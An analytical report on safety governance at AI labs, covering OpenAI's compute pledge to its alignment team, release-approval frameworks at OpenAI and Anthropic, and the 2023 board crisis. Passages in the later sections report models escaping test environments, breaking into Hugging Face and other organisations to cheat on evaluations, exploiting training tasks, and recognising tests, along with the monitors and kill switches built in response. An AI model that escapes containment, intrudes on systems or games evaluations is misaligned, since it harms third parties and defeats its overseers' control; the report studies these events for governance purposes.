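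When a company closes an alignment team, the members may carry on their work elsewhere, so the closure doesn't prove that the work has stopped. But the work becomes harder to count, because once the researchers are spread across the organisation, the chips they use may no longer appear as a separate item in any budget.

### How a promised fifth can shrink

OpenAI promised the new team a fifth of the compute that the company had secured by July 2023. As OpenAI acquired more chips, that fixed amount would become a smaller share of the total. Many readers thought the company had promised more. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety wrote that the team had "20% of OpenAI's compute". The South China Morning Post described a fifth of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include chips that the company had yet to buy.

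Suppose that the company's computing capacity, or fleet, grows 2.5 times a year. After $t$ years, a block equal to 20 percent of the original fleet makes up this share of the current one:

$$s_t = \frac{20\%}{2.5^{\,t}}$$

| Years after the promise | Size of fleet | Share held by the fixed block | Block needed to keep a 20% share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 0.2 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 8% | 0.5 |
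| 2 | 6.25 | 3.2% | 1.25 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 1.3% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 39.1 | 0.5% | 7.8 |

The assumed growth rate is plausible, since Anthropic spent more on compute in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. If growth were slower, at 1.5 times a year, the share would fall more slowly but would still be only 4 percent after four years.

The promise also had no delivery schedule. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years with the bulk in the fourth. If one fleet-year is the whole July 2023 fleet running for a year, 20 percent of that fleet for four years comes to 0.8 fleet-years, and 5 percent comes to 0.2. If the fleet grew as in the table and the team got 20 percent of all of it, the total would be about 5.1 fleet-years, or 25 times the smallest figure.

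The pledge is too vague for outsiders to prove a breach from its wording alone. The four years run until July 2027, and OpenAI had written that it expected "many teams to contribute", so it could count work done outside the Superalignment team. If the pledge lets OpenAI leave most of the compute to the fourth year, the company could refuse nearly every request during the team's ten months and still claim to be on course. Kahn's sources do establish that the team received far less than its members and the public had reason to expect.

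No specific person was responsible for supplying the team's compute. OpenAI's post named Sutskever and Leike as leaders of the research, but it did not name an executive who had to provide the compute or explain a shortfall. The team therefore had to request its share through the same process as everyone else, and the people who decided on its requests were also responsible for the company's other research and technology.

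The process has stayed much the same. By December 2025 Chen was helping to rank about 300 projects and decide which ideas got compute in a laboratory of about 500 people, according to Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). In February 2026 the Financial Times reported in *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* that researchers had to apply to top executives for computing "credits". Chen told the newspaper that long-term, foundational research took up most of the company's compute. That category is much broader than alignment, so his statement doesn't show how much of the compute went to alignment.

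A manager in this position can turn down alignment researchers without bad motives. A capability team can often point to a measured gain from its last allocation, for the reasons discussed under incentives above. The manager might also doubt that 25 people could make good use of a fifth of the company's chips. But a reserved budget is supposed to settle that question in advance, so it isn't really reserved if alignment researchers must argue for it again every quarter.

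### A budget that outsiders could check

A company that wanted to make a firmer promise would first have to define the total to which the percentage applies. The safest total is all the computing capacity it owns or rents in a quarter, including the chips that serve customers. If the percentage applied only to "research compute", managers could shrink the promised amount by relabelling research as product development. The choice of total makes a sizeable difference, because at least 66 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use, so 10 percent of all compute spending would equal at most about 15 percent of that part.

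Counting chips isn't enough, because newer ones are faster. If $h_i$ is the number of hours available on chips of type $i$, and $p_i$ is their speed relative to a reference chip, the total is

$$D=\sum_i h_i p_i$$

Suppose a company has 100,000 old chips and 50,000 new ones that are three times as fast. It could give 30,000 old chips to alignment and claim that alignment gets 20 percent of its chips, though they would provide only 12 percent of its computing power.

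The next requirement is a minimum share of compute that the company must deliver every quarter. This prevents the company from postponing most of the compute to the final year, and the amount delivered grows with the fleet. With the growth in the table, a minimum of 5 percent would supply about 1.3 fleet-years over four years, against 0.8 for a fixed fifth of the original fleet. Nobody has shown what the right percentage is, and OpenAI did not explain in its post how it chose 20. A company could start with the share its alignment staff can use well and raise it as it hires more of them.

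Alignment staff would also need a right to use the reserved chips. One named person, such as the head of alignment, would decide which experiments run, and the software that assigns chips to jobs would give those experiments priority. The reserve should include blocks of fast chips in one place, because a large training run needs thousands of connected chips for weeks.

To keep chips from standing idle when the alignment staff had no experiment ready, the head of alignment could lend them to other teams, on condition that those teams return them within a day. The company would not count lent chips as delivered to the alignment staff. An executive who needed to take chips back in an emergency would have to sign an order, send it to the board and set a date for returning them.

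Work that serves both capability and alignment is the hardest to write rules for. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic's staff froze changes to the tasks its models train on in April 2026 and spent about a month repairing them. They had found faults in more than 10 percent of the tasks, including some that a model could pass by cheating. The company found that models trained on such tasks were more willing to do harmful things to succeed, so fixing the tasks is alignment work. It probably also makes the models more capable, because a model learns little from a broken task.

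If all such work counted towards the floor, a company could fill it with product improvements. If none counted, managers might discourage useful joint projects. A workable rule is to record joint work separately and let it fill at most, say, a quarter of the floor. The rest would have to go to projects that no product or capability team has asked for, such as finding out whether a model hides its intentions from testers. Resources used to monitor models while they serve customers would have their own entry, since they grow with sales and support no new research. Staff could still mislabel projects, so someone would have to compare a sample of proposals with the experiments that were actually run.

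Every quarter, the company would report its total computing capacity and how much of it the alignment staff had reserved, used, lent out and lost to emergency orders. The board, not the head of research, would choose an auditor to check the report against cloud suppliers' bills and the logs of the software that assigns chips. The company could publish percentages and keep its total capacity secret.

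Under these rules, the Superalignment team would not have had to beg for flex compute. The board would have seen a shortfall in a report for the third quarter of 2023, while Sutskever was still a director. But the rules would not have stopped an executive with the power to abolish the budget, so they must also specify who can change the reserve.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026

Chen reportedly told MIT Technology Review in September 2026 that OpenAI had shifted 5 to 10 percent of its compute to safety work. If this is right, the total amount of compute is large, probably far more than a fifth of the company's 2023 fleet. But the figure comes from one reported remark by an executive, and safety work is a broader category than alignment research. The percentage alone also doesn't show whether this is a lasting minimum or a peak of a few weeks.

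This figure is easy to confuse with another from the previous month. After its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI introduced AI monitors that watch its most capable models at work. The monitors add about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work they cover, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* points out that this does not mean a fifth of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers goes to alignment.

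Monitoring alone could nevertheless account for much or all of Chen's figure. If the monitors cover a fraction $f$ of the company's other computing work, their share of the new total is

$$\frac{0.2f}{1+0.2f}$$

This comes to 4.8 percent when they cover a quarter of the work and 9.1 percent when they cover half. OpenAI could therefore truthfully report a shift of 5 to 10 percent without giving its alignment researchers any more chips. Whether it has done so is unknown. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that by 18 November its monitors covered most uses of its frontier models inside and outside the company.

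Anthropic has disclosed more about how it divides its staff than about how it divides its computing power. On 31 August it said that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also said that researchers had temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and that product teams had stopped developing most new features. The company had begun this effort in early April, months before it disclosed the summer's incidents. The effort was a real sacrifice for the business, because the 150 engineers equal nearly 3 percent of the 5,300 people Anthropic employed in September, and a larger share of its April staff, which was presumably smaller.

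However, the 150 Anthropic engineers did not move to alignment research, and their reassignment was temporary. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had met them by early summer.

By 30 November, Anthropic had transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. That day, Dario Amodei announced in an essay that the company was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. He also postponed the training of the next model. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* notes that the announcement came two weeks after the company sold shares to the public, when a drop in their price would have been especially unwelcome.

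A hundred people would be about 2 percent of the September workforce, but moving senior leaders out of capability research probably slows that research more than moving the same number of other employees would, because the leaders know how the models are trained and can get things done across the company. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many of them will do alignment research rather than security, how long they will stay, or whether the company will hire people to fill their old jobs.

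Headcount has also become a less accurate measure of effort. In September, OpenAI reported that its AI agents did 3.1 days of work for every day a person worked (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). At that rate, ten researchers direct the equivalent of 31 more workers, although an agent's day of work may be worth less than a person's. The agents run on the same scarce chips as the company's other work, so a company could double its alignment staff and still widen the gap between alignment and capability research if it gave the new staff few chips and its capability researchers many.

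## Who can halt a training run or a release

Alignment researchers with enough chips and staff may find that a new model is dangerous. Their company's safety framework, its published rules on which risks require which safeguards, partly determines whether the company then stops training the model or holds back its release. Twelve companies published such frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The companies wrote their own rules, but lawmakers increasingly build them into reporting requirements.

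### A model's path through OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and wants to sell it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff must first test it for dangerous abilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. The aim is to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

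The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because refusals would hide what it can do. They compare its scores with capability levels OpenAI set beforehand. A model with "High" cyber capability could, for example, automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A "Critical" one could, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them.

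Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper tests. If the model reaches the High threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which sets out how the harm could happen, how well each protection works and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the protections inadequate and proposes others. OpenAI asks it to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, so members must consider the disruption a delay would cause before their advice reaches the executive who would have to deal with it.

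At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision. He can accept the remaining risk, and he can decide without the advisory group, which OpenAI explicitly says has no power to "filibuster". OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's chair and members to one-year terms, so an adviser who wants another term needs the goodwill of the person they advise. The group can make one decision itself, which is whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear.

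The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. An agreement with California's attorney general also lets the committee halt a release (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). But the framework doesn't require the chief executive to wait for the committee before a launch. If the committee learns of a problem only after the launch, it can have the model withdrawn, but it can't undo what people have already done with it.

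OpenAI set a firmer rule for Critical models, which need safeguards during development. In 2025 it had not worked out which safeguards would be good enough, so it promised to "halt further development" of any such model until it had.

The advisory group depends on evidence that other employees prepare. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided the work of the team that assesses catastrophic risks among existing teams. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. On either account, the advisory group and the employees who prepare its evidence all work for the executive who makes the decision.

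The framework's published text dates from April 2025, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting it. By November the company had added earlier reviews, and it now requires one before employees can use a research model and another before the public can. OpenAI wrote that it "may" take these judgements to the advisory group, with oversight by the board's committee, so it is unclear how often either body sees a model before its release.

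### Two approvals at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is built around a Risk Report, produced every three to six months, that covers all the company's public models and some internal ones. Staff who know the subject test the models and draft the report, and separate internal reviewers look for weaknesses in it. The draft and the reviewers' criticisms then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company can go ahead with its plans to train or release models. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards.

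If a new model arrives between reports and is significantly more capable than the models in the last one, Anthropic must explain publicly how it changes the analysis. The officer also approves decisions to develop or release models, interprets the policy when its wording is unclear, and sees that the work gets enough resources. Anthropic did not specify in the policy who appoints or dismisses the officer, or what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. The policy seems to let either of them block a plan by refusing to approve it.

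The board and the Trust must give their own approval only when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risks that rivals already create. This requirement is well placed, because a company in a race can nearly always make that argument. Outside review is required only if Anthropic has removed important information from the public report and a model is "highly capable", meaning that it could compress two years of AI progress into one. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls this a very high bar. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic's version history (2026) lists further changes up to version 3.3, in May, but none concerns who approves a model.

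Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, found nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly gives the board the final say on a powerful but potentially dangerous model. The scaling policy gives that decision to the chief executive and the officer, but Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary.

Google DeepMind also sets capability thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework. In the 2025 versions, when a model reaches a threshold, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough for a particular use. The company makes the model generally available only after an internal governance body accepts the case. A group may be harder for one manager to pressure than a single official, but it is also harder to hold any one person responsible for the group's mistakes.

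### When the evidence is late

Suppose a company wants to launch a model on Friday, but its test of whether the model helps people make biological weapons won't finish until Tuesday. The table shows what happens under four ways of sharing the launch decision.

| Design | Who has to make the case | What happens on Friday | Closest example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice | Safety staff must persuade the executive to wait | The executive may launch | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |
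| Veto | The veto holder must decide to object | The launch goes ahead unless the holder acts | The power of OpenAI's board committee to halt a release |
| Two required approvals | The launch team must persuade two people | The launch waits unless both accept the gap in the evidence | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Hold until safety is shown | The launch team must show that the model is safe enough | The launch waits | OpenAI's 2025 rule for Critical models |

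If nobody acts, a launch goes ahead under an advisory or veto system, but not if it requires approval or is on hold. When a late test would delay the launch, the product team has a reason to start the test early and to lend it staff and chips. Under an advisory system, a slow test does the product team no harm and may even help it.

A veto may not be much stronger than advice in practice, because its holder has to notice a problem and then stop a launch before any results have confirmed it. Directors who meet a few times a year would find this difficult, and even a well-informed holder may not want to lose goodwill over a suspicion.

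Two approvals protect best when the approvers make different mistakes. Suppose each would wrongly approve a dangerous model 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both will do so only 4 percent of the time. Now suppose that the second approver simply follows the first in a fraction $c$ of cases and judges independently in the rest. If $p$ is each person's error rate, the chance that both approve a dangerous model is

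$$p\,\bigl(c+(1-c)\,p\bigr)$$

With $p$ at 20 percent and $c$ at one half, this comes to 12 percent, three times the figure for independent judges. Anthropic's two approvers read the same report and work for the same company, so their errors are probably far from independent. A second approver also adds false alarms. If each approver would wrongly block 10 percent of safe models, two independent approvers would together block 19 percent.

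A hold puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, but someone still has to decide when the proof is good enough. If the chief executive decides alone, a hold is little more than an ordinary executive decision with more documentation. The standards also require judgement. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, while Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" and concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good one. Companies are reluctant to adopt a very strict standard because some models can recognise that they are being tested, so such a standard might stop all development.

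Pausing work is easier on a small scale. The monitors that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face attack check for signs that a model is misbehaving, such as by stealing data or getting round its restrictions. If a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's further output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. Staff can follow a pause rule like this because interrupting one job for an afternoon causes little disruption, while interrupting a launch that customers and investors expect is much more disruptive.

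### Rules that a company can rewrite

A company can also change its framework. At OpenAI, the advisory group makes a recommendation on proposed changes and the chief executive decides, though the board can reverse him. The person the rules are supposed to restrain can therefore relax them. Anthropic's process is stricter, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can only propose changes, which the board must approve after consulting the Trust. But Anthropic may publish a new version the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning.

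Both companies have loosened rules and given reasons. OpenAI once promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", but dropped the limit in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). It said its staff had not used the "low" and "medium" levels when applying the framework. OpenAI now allows the release of a model rated High once the safeguards are good enough. Some safety experts praised the new version for its clearer categories, while others worried about it. The new version also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI would have to announce the change, remain more protective than the rival, and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase.

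In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The next version of its policy allowed six months because, the company said, the shorter interval led to rushed work. That may well be true, and staff do learn things about testing that nobody could have known when they wrote the rules. But when a company extends a deadline just after missing it, outsiders can't tell whether it did so to improve the testing or to suit itself.

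The problem is worst when a valuable model is already awaiting release. OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 7 August 2026 it determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. It announced the framework update eleven days later, and on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra its first Critical model. OpenAI was deciding which protections were good enough for a Critical model while Astra's release depended on that decision. It paused a good deal of Astra work, but some training and testing continued in environments that met its new security standards. This satisfied the 2025 promise to halt development only if those standards count as the missing safeguards, and it was up to OpenAI to decide whether they did.

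A company could reduce this temptation by applying a looser rule only to models it starts training after the change. Stricter rules could take effect at once.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic made a much larger change on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy took effect. Under earlier versions, it had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. It now separates the steps it will take alone from a more ambitious list it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally.

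Anthropic's main reason was the same collective problem as in the race model. It argued that if one careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. It had also found that listing in advance the exact controls future models would need was too rigid.

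In place of the old pledge, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", along with the Risk Reports. It also made two conditional promises to delay:

- If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
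- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong protections, it will delay as needed until its own are at least as good.

Neither promise applies in a close race against even one careless rival. In the race model, companies cut safety most when they are close together, so Anthropic's promises apply only in the conditions where they are easiest to keep. Anthropic itself judges whether those conditions hold, and it admits that it will often know too little about its competitors to be sure.

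Under the old pledge, a lack of adequate safeguards was enough to stop a model. Now the chief executive and the officer can approve a high-risk model if they explain why the benefits justify the risk. GovAI sees some value in this openness, because Anthropic can tell the public that the industry's overall risk is unacceptably high even when the company chooses to continue.

Critics felt misled. One wrote that in almost every conversation about the policy, Anthropic employees had called it an explicit commitment and invited outsiders to hold the company to it. People had presumably relied on such assurances when they took jobs there or defended the company in public.

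The best defence of the change is that Anthropic would have broken the pledge under pressure, so the pledge gave people false comfort and admitting this in advance was more honest. However, a firm pledge can be useful even if it might eventually fail, because staff can cite it in a budget meeting and executives who want to break it have to do so in public. Anthropic gave up those benefits before it faced the situation it feared.

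In April the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks doing so is appropriate. That freedom proved important in November, but it doesn't give anyone inside the company grounds to insist on a pause.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the pauses that followed

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on an internal evaluation. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. OpenAI acknowledged that safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test, according to Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026). It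 also had not been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The break-in happened during testing, well before most of the rules in OpenAI's framework apply. Other companies had the same gap. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal enquired. Strict approval before release would not have prevented these break-ins, because a model with internet access can do damage while it is being tested for danger. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters that models inside the laboratories "haven't necessarily gone through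 a bunch of safety testing".

The companies then made several expensive decisions. Public accounts mostly attribute them to the company rather than to a named person, so it is hard to know how much the formal process contributed.

| Decision | Trigger | Timing | Who decided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic freezes changes to its training tasks (April) | Staff found faults in more than 10 percent of them | Before the company disclosed any break-in | Attributed to the company's staff |
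| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and holds its largest planned run (August) | The Hugging Face break-in and signs that Astra might be Critical | After harm to another company | Attributed to the company |
| OpenAI halts training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days (September) | A model in training reached the internet | After an escape | Attributed to the company |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Its researchers raised safety concerns | Before release | The company, after staff objected |
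| Anthropic delays training by at least six weeks and adds a 14-day hold (November) | No incident, according to its chief executive | Before any known harm from the new model | Announced by the chief executive, Dario Amodei |

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped its frontier models in research clusters from doing any work that let them run code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each kind of work before allowing it to resume. In August it also paused reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security reports "significant costs and delays to frontier research". Alignment researchers also need frontier models, so a general halt can stop their experiments. OpenAI tried to limit this by moving safety and alignment work to the secured systems first.

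Those measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September a research model in training exploited a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses and gained limited access to the internet. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI began both this pause and the August one only after a model had escaped. Together they interrupted training for about 25 days in two months, though they covered different work.

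The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that safety staff can influence a release. The company halted the rollout after its researchers voiced concerns, and said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour, KTVU reports. But the researchers spoke in September, eight days after an escape and two months after a widely reported attack, and executives might not have listened to them in June. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging an "internal culture" that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has yet tested these allegations.

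Anthropic's freeze in April, described above, was a smaller decision that staff made while they repaired faulty training tasks. The delay Amodei announced on 30 November affected the whole company. Anthropic had planned to begin training its next model that month but postponed it until January at the earliest to meet higher standards of security and alignment first. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by then. Mathur reports that Amodei considered six weeks substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead.

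Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it may use any new frontier model to build that model's successors. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps create a more capable one. The wait applies even if nobody has found a fault, but it only delays that use and can't block it. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the difference to competition and to investors who want new models quickly. Deception or hidden aims may take longer than 14 days to find, so the wait will protect much more if a worrying result or an unfinished test automatically extends it.

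Anthropic began the November delay before the new model had caused any known harm, although its promises in version 3.0 required a delay only in special circumstances. The delay therefore depended on the judgement of the people in charge, who can end it in the same way. Amodei has called for a law that would let regulators block the training, internal use or commercial release of a model if they found its risks unacceptable, so that neither he nor his competitors would have the final decision.

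## Control by a nonprofit board at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive decides whether a model is safe enough to sell, but he answers to directors chosen by a charity. The arrangement is meant to give the final say to people who don't owe investors a profit. In November 2023 the charity's directors used their strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned to the job five days later, by which time most of those directors were leaving the board.

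### A charity in charge of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, and training large models soon cost more than donors were giving. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, and put the nonprofit's board in control of it. Altman has testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

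The subsidiary capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, so an investment of $10 million could return up to $1 billion. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. If $V$ is everything the company ever pays out and $K$ is the sum of all the caps, the nonprofit's share is

$$\max(V-K,\ 0)$$

The caps on investors' returns were meant for the extreme case in which AGI made one company richer than any before it. They did little to reduce everyday commercial pressure, because an investor who had tripled their money was still below the cap and would gain from further profit.

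OpenAI relied on the board to resist that pressure. The directors owed their duties to the mission. Only a minority of them could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion by 2023, had no board seat. But much of the staff's pay came as a share in the company's future profits, so the people who built the models stood to gain from growth.

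### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November the board fired Altman on a video call. Four of the six directors had agreed to remove him: Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The other two directors were Altman and Brockman, the company's president. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave no examples. It made Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Microsoft heard only minutes before the public did. The board also removed Brockman as its chair, and he resigned from the company that evening.

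On Saturday, investors and senior staff pressed the board to reinstate Altman. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, wrote to employees that the firing resulted from a breakdown in communication, not from misconduct or safety practices.

Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Around midnight Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

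On Monday the staff published a letter to the board, which more than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. They threatened to join Altman at Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned, and said Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Sutskever also signed and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

Late on Tuesday the two sides reached an agreement, and Altman returned as chief executive under a new three-member board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair. The other members were the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only director to stay.

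At the time, many employees were waiting to sell some of their shares. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. The sale might have collapsed with Altman gone.

### Why the board lost

The board had formal authority to hire and fire the chief executive, but it had no legal power to make researchers come to work or investors provide money. Without them, the company was worth little.

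An employee deciding whether to leave would have compared two jobs. Let $m$ be the value of a job at Microsoft and $w$ the value of staying at an OpenAI without Altman, leaving aside the share sale. If the employee hoped to sell shares worth $S$, and the sale would go ahead without Altman with probability $q$, leaving was the better choice when

$$m > w + qS$$

Before the dismissal, an employee with $2 million of shares to sell was nearly certain to be able to sell them, and would have given up almost the whole $2 million by leaving. If the dismissal cut the chance of a sale to 10 percent, staying was worth only $200,000 more than $w$. The sale had given employees a reason to stay at OpenAI, and by putting it at risk the board gave them a reason to want Altman back. Microsoft's offer then gave them a safe place to go, which made their threat to leave believable.

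Signing the letter was also a much smaller sacrifice than leaving. Someone who would never have moved to Microsoft could still sign in the hope of rescuing the sale, or because everyone else had. So not all 700 signers would necessarily have left, and many may have just thought the board was wrong. But the directors couldn't tell who was bluffing, and losing even half the staff would have crippled the company.

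The directors could have let that happen. According to the staff letter, they had told executives that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". That position is coherent for a charity with no duty to protect investors. However, Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, and with OpenAI's researchers it could have continued the same work under a board that answers to ordinary shareholders. Refusing to give in would probably have moved capability research out of the nonprofit's control without stopping it.

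In return for the board giving in, Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain their board seats, and Altman accepted an independent investigation. The board might have got more if it had had a lasting successor ready and had given staff and investors an explanation detailed enough to divide them. The episode shows that the power of dismissal is weak when nearly all the staff oppose the decision. Opposition might not be so widespread if the dismissal were over a documented danger that many researchers also feared.

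### The disputed motive

The evidence supports a more complicated account of the dismissal than the common one, in which a safety-minded board tried to stop a commercially minded chief executive. Shear, whom the board had appointed, wrote on the Monday that it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

The law firm WilmerHale then investigated Altman's dismissal for the new board. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders can't check how the investigators weighed the evidence. Stokel-Walker describes the events behind the dismissal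 as still contested.

In her own account that May, Toner said Altman had withheld information from the board for years, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said that on several occasions he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the breakdown in trust was partly about safety, because directors can't oversee precautions if they can't believe what the chief executive tells them. But that complaint is different from an objection to a particular model or launch.

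More evidence came out after Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival, sued the company for abandoning its charitable purpose. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors before the dismissal. In it he accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of his material had come from Murati, and the complaints were mainly about honesty and management.

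Safety was more prominent at the trial in spring 2026. Toner testified by video that the nonprofit's original mission was "deeply related" to safety, and former directors and an employee said they had raised concerns about safety processes, Courthouse News reports. A director who had voted to dismiss Altman, former safety employee Rosie Campbell and an expert on nonprofit governance all suggested to the jury that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission, according to Piedmont Exedra.

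This testimony supported Musk's side of the case. OpenAI argued that he was mainly trying to damage a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. When Musk's lawyer said business associates had called Altman deceptive and a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that." *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he defended his honesty to the jury. The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict was on Musk's claims about the charity, so it doesn't settle why the directors acted in 2023. Most likely, they no longer believed what Altman told them, and they thought he had misled them on several subjects, including safety.

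### The 2025 restructuring

After Altman's return, OpenAI wanted to replace the capped subsidiary with a company that could sell ordinary shares. Under early versions of the plan, the nonprofit would mainly have handed out grants and had little control over the business. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect the charity's assets. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petitioners had "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. By then it had agreed to keep the nonprofit in control.

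State attorneys general had a say because they supervise charities on the public's behalf. OpenAI operates in California and is incorporated in Delaware, so it needed the attorneys general of both states not to object. Neither objected, and OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025.

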